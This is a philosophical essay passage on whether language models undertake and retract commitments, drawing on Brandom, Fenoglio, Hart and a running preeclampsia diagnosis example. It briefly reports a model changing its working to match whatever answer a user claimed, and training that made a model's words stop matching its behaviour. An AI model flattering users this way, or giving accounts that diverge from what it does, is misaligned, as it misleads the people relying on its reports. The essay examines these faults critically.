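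Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for this weakness in Claude Sonnet's answer to whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested it by making the model discuss the subject in morally loaded terms and by stipulating a research finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools in our space of reasons and that the models aren't yet clear participants in it.

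One answer from one model is very little evidence about models in general. The result is also ambiguous. Suppose Grant stopped denying preeclampsia and acted as if he had never denied it. His colleagues would think he was playing the game badly, but they would still hold him to what he had said. It would be better evidence that a model has no commitments if withdrawing a claim made no difference to what it said and did afterwards.

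A model can also retract too easily. In Brandom's game a challenger needs grounds, but Claude 3.5 Haiku adjusted its working on the cosine problem to fit whatever answer the user claimed to have got. A model that gives up a diagnosis whenever someone objects, even without grounds, isn't keeping track of which claims it is entitled to make.

Researchers could test for both faults. Suppose a model has diagnosed preeclampsia. In one conversation a doctor says only "I don't think so", and in another he reports that the monitor was faulty and that three new readings were normal. The model should keep its diagnosis in the first and weaken or withdraw it in the second. If it withdraws the diagnosis, it should also stop recommending treatment that makes sense only for preeclampsia, both immediately and after twenty questions about something else. Circuit analysis could help show whether the preeclampsia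 features were still driving the model's advice, which would mean it had retracted the diagnosis in words only.

Even a model that passed might repeat the diagnosis it had retracted the next day. A conversation doesn't normally change a model's weights, so a nurse who pasted the original notes into a new one would probably get the diagnosis of preeclampsia again. If Patel retracted a diagnosis and then gave it again from the same notes, she would be going back on her word. It is less clear what the model has done, because the retraction might belong to the network, which serves every conversation, or only to that one exchange. Engineers can give a model a record of earlier conversations, so this obstacle needn't be permanent.

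Keeping one's word is also central to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, which argues that people who give reasons then regulate their behavior to match. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone with even less experience the next week, her colleagues will complain, and knowing this gives her a motive to be consistent. Some experiments support this idea. People who had defended a choice of face they hadn't made kept picking that face when later asked to choose again. In a similar experiment, many people who received false feedback about their opinion of a policy adopted the opinion attributed to them. The change could still be present a week later, especially in those who had given reasons for it.

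So a reason that someone made up can become a real one, but only from then on. If the recruiter actually rejected the applicant because of his accent, her later consistency doesn't change that, and he still has grounds for complaint.

The paper mainly draws a contrast with methods like LIME, in which one program explains another's decisions and a wrong explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. A language model differs because it reads its own earlier text, so a reason it has given can affect what it writes next. This is at least a short-lived form of self-regulation. But training can make a model's words stop matching its behaviour, as happened in Google's run with the accidental penalty.

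### Could behaviour settle the matter?

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that no test of this kind could show that a model undertakes commitments. Fenoglio accepts that models have some ability to report on themselves. Models trained to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behaviour, and when researchers insert a concept's representation into a model's activations, the model can sometimes report the concept, though very unreliably. But Fenoglio treats these as causal facts about the model. For Fenoglio, the criterion for having commitments is "not behavioral but positional", because a participant occupies a position in which others can challenge and sanction her and she bears the consequences if she loses her entitlement.

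Fenoglio says that in exchanges between people and language models, only the people enforce standards of correctness, only they are accountable, and an output has practical standing only if they take it up. A more powerful model wouldn't change this but would make it easier to forget. Fenoglio says the same of conventions that groups of models develop among themselves, which count as norms only if people take them up at some stage.

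The claim that only people enforce correctness is doubtful as a description of what happens. A model can flag a contradiction between a doctor's latest claim and what he said five minutes earlier, which looks very much like Brandom's scorekeeping. Fenoglio would say that the model merely produces a sentence that the doctor may or may not treat as a correction.

Fenoglio supports the criterion mainly by arguing that no fact about an isolated system determines which rule it is following. But this is just as true of Patel. Nothing about her behaviour or her brain, considered alone, implies that she is committed to anything, so the argument can't distinguish her from a machine. On Fenoglio's account, she differs from the model because she occupies a position in a practice and it doesn't. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. If they could,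 people would have to decide when a system *ought* to have it, and its behaviour would surely be relevant to that decision.

Brandom seems to give behaviour considerable weight. In 2008 he defended the Turing test as a suitable test of whether a machine thinks. A machine passes this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if people who converse with it can't tell it from a person. Including harder conversations, such as an argument about a diagnosis, would answer the objection that much conversation has little to do with reasons. For example, someone who tells a speaker "Your lecture was fantastic!" doesn't usually expect to have to defend the claim.

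Brandom accepts such a test, but he also argues that no regularity in behaviour determines what is correct. These views are compatible if passing the test makes it *proper* to treat a machine as committed but isn't what its commitments consist of. Similarly, Patel's colleagues can properly trust her because of her good record, even though it doesn't guarantee that her next diagnosis is right.

Marchettoni (2014) argues in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* that Brandom can't separate norms from behaviour. Brandom explains commitments by people's attitudes, such as treating a speaker as bound by what she said. Marchettoni suggests that we can translate talk of these attitudes into talk of dispositions, without using normative words. If this is right, having commitments would depend only on dispositions, which a machine can have, so a machine's behaviour could completely settle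 whether it has commitments. Brandom can resist the translation by insisting that the attitudes themselves can be correct or incorrect. But then only those already playing the game can decide whether a newcomer belongs in it, and they may be prejudiced or easily fooled.

Arai and Tsugawa offer the naturalist a different description, using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between seeing a norm from inside a practice and seeing it from outside. Someone who knew nothing about traffic law could watch a junction and predict that cars will stop when the light turns red. A driver at the same junction treats the red light as a reason to stop and criticises people who ignore it. Arai and Tsugawa think an outsider could likewise describe everything that happens between people and language models as dispositions and computation, while insiders talk about correct and incorrect answers.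 They conclude that norms are compatible with naturalism, but they leave open whether language models are rational agents.

This is a reasonable way to show that nothing supernatural happens when people exchange reasons, but it doesn't help Grant much, because he is one of the people exchanging them. When a model suggests preeclampsia, he has to decide whether to respond as he would to a colleague or to a monitor. For now the monitor is the safer comparison, because if his objection changes the model's answer today, he can't count on the change lasting until tomorrow.

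### What the person who answers can cite

A person who has to answer for a diagnosis needs grounds she can cite. Suppose an obstetrician accepted a model's suggestion of preeclampsia and now has to defend her decision. Which grounds are useful depends on what she is asked, and she will usually need other people to vouch for them.

| Question | What she can cite | Who else may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
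| Why suspect preeclampsia? | The blood pressure, the pain and the liver results | The midwife and the laboratory |
| Why listen to this model at all? | A trial on similar patients | The researchers who ran the trial |
| Did the model rely on the symptoms, or only on the pregnancy? | An attribution graph and the experiments that tested it | The researchers who made the graph |
| Should the hospital be using the model? | How patients have fared with it and without it | The hospital's managers |

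The graph helps with the third question because that question is about the model. She can cite the graph without accepting that the model has reasons of its own, which Graff denies.

She won't always need a graph. Sparrow and Flenady say it may be enough that someone with a record of good judgment has found the machine reliable over time. A graph is more useful when the machine's past reliability is a poor guide, such as when the patient is unlike those in the trial or similar models have learned shortcuts. A graph may also take away part of her defence. If it shows that the model would have suggested preeclampsia for almost any pregnant woman, she can no longer cite the model's agreement as support, though she can still cite the blood pressure.

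Somebody has to vouch for the graph as well. Few obstetricians could tell whether its labels are accurate or whether it omits a step, so the obstetrician would have to rely on an interpretability researcher, as she relies on the laboratory for the liver results. The researcher can answer for the graph because she can explain how she labelled the features and can test a disputed connection by suppressing a feature and seeing what changes. If a program produced the graph and nobody tested it, the obstetrician has one more output that no one can defend. She may be worse off than before, since a patient's lawyer could say that she had the model's workings in front of her and should have spotted the mistake.
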